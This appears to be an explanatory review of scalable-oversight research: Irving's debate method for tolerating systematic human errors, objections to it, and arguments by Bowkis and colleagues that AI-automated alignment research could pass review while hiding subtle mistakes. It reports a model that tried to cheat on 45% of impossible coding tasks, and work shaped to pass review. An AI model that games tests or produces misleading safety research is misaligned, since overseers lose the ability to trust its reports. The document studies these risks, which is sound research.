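*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a method for avoiding systematic human errors without knowing what they are. It builds on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and humans answer only small questions that the argument depends on. Irving assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

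One AI, Alice, defends the claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob can change the human answers to any set of questions to whatever he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. Alice must win despite these changes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can do so exactly when she has an argument that would still hold with that many wrong answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can rewrite two answers. Alice claims that a television is good value. If her case depends entirely on people's false belief that expensive televisions last longer, Bob corrects that answer and wins. As long as people are wrong on at most two questions, Bob can correct all their mistakes.

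The method blocks bad arguments but also rejects some good ones, because he can rewrite correct answers too. A true claim will lose if it rests on a single answer, but will survive if it has three separate arguments that are each sufficient on their own.

Bob's set of questions would usually be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. The developer can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that. It is also unclear how much of the result holds for debaters with limited ability.

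A harder problem is deciding which questions the error rate ε refers to. It could be the fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong, but a debate may consist almost entirely of strange ones. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and the debaters concentrate on that 1%, a low overall error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers that matter. The developer can avoid this mismatch by measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which are observable, but then needs some reason to think that people are rarely wrong about them.

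Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected in a comment that experiments can't establish ε when nobody knows the true answers. He also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. In his analogy, an infallible oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the humans. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

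Irving offered two ways to set ε. Where larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

Dai's objection largely stands. Comparing quick answers with careful ones measures only the errors that more care removes, but Recchia's participants took more care and grew more confident in wrong answers. A developer that raises ε as far as it can without losing usefulness may still have less protection than it needs. Irving's reply didn't address the analogy with the oracle. That analogy describes a worst case, and evaluators should do better on claims supported by many kinds of evidence, but they could have the same problem with a claim about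 one unusual television.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. He proposed that capable AI systems study these patterns and correct for them. People would first have to establish, perhaps through debate, that the AI was trustworthy enough to do this research honestly.

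### Mistakes that pass review

Errors that human reviewers share become more serious when AI systems do the research meant to make later systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Some of this work, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly. Training an AI on people's approval of this work favours mistakes that people don't notice.

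Even without training, review changes which mistakes remain. Suppose 300 research reports contain an obvious error and 100 contain a subtle one, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The approved reports include 15 with obvious errors and 90 with subtle ones, so the subtle share of errors rises from 25% to 86%. Training on the reviewers' decisions adds to this effect, because the AI learns to write more reports like those that passed.

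Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems face stronger pressure than human researchers do to produce work that passes review, and they give several other reasons why AI mistakes could be harder to catch. An AI might make errors that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. It could also produce more work than people have time to check, or use arguments that people can't follow.

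Even correct findings can mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If the odds that the AI is safe start at even and each result is twice as likely if it is safe as if it isn't, ten independent results would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. But if the papers share one doubtful assumption and the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1. Existing debate methods lack a good way to combine such evidence, and they rely on a person to judge each small question correctly.

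The evidence for this argument is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from early 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch. The tests show that training can produce bad work that aims to pass a test, but not how often the work contains mistakes that reviewers miss, which is hard to measure because the mistakes go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would at least measure how well reviewers find planted errors.

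In most fields, later results expose many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that relying on later results is dangerous when judging whether a very powerful AI is safe, because the full test would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. A delayed judgment based on that outcome would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

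Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing so safely, though he also considers failure plausible. He expects that people can evaluate experimental work much as they evaluate other science, and that AI systems could do a great deal of it to prepare for the more conceptual work. The disagreement is partly about how much safety research produces results that people can check without taking the risk they are trying to assess. Developers can use such results to audit the AI's research.
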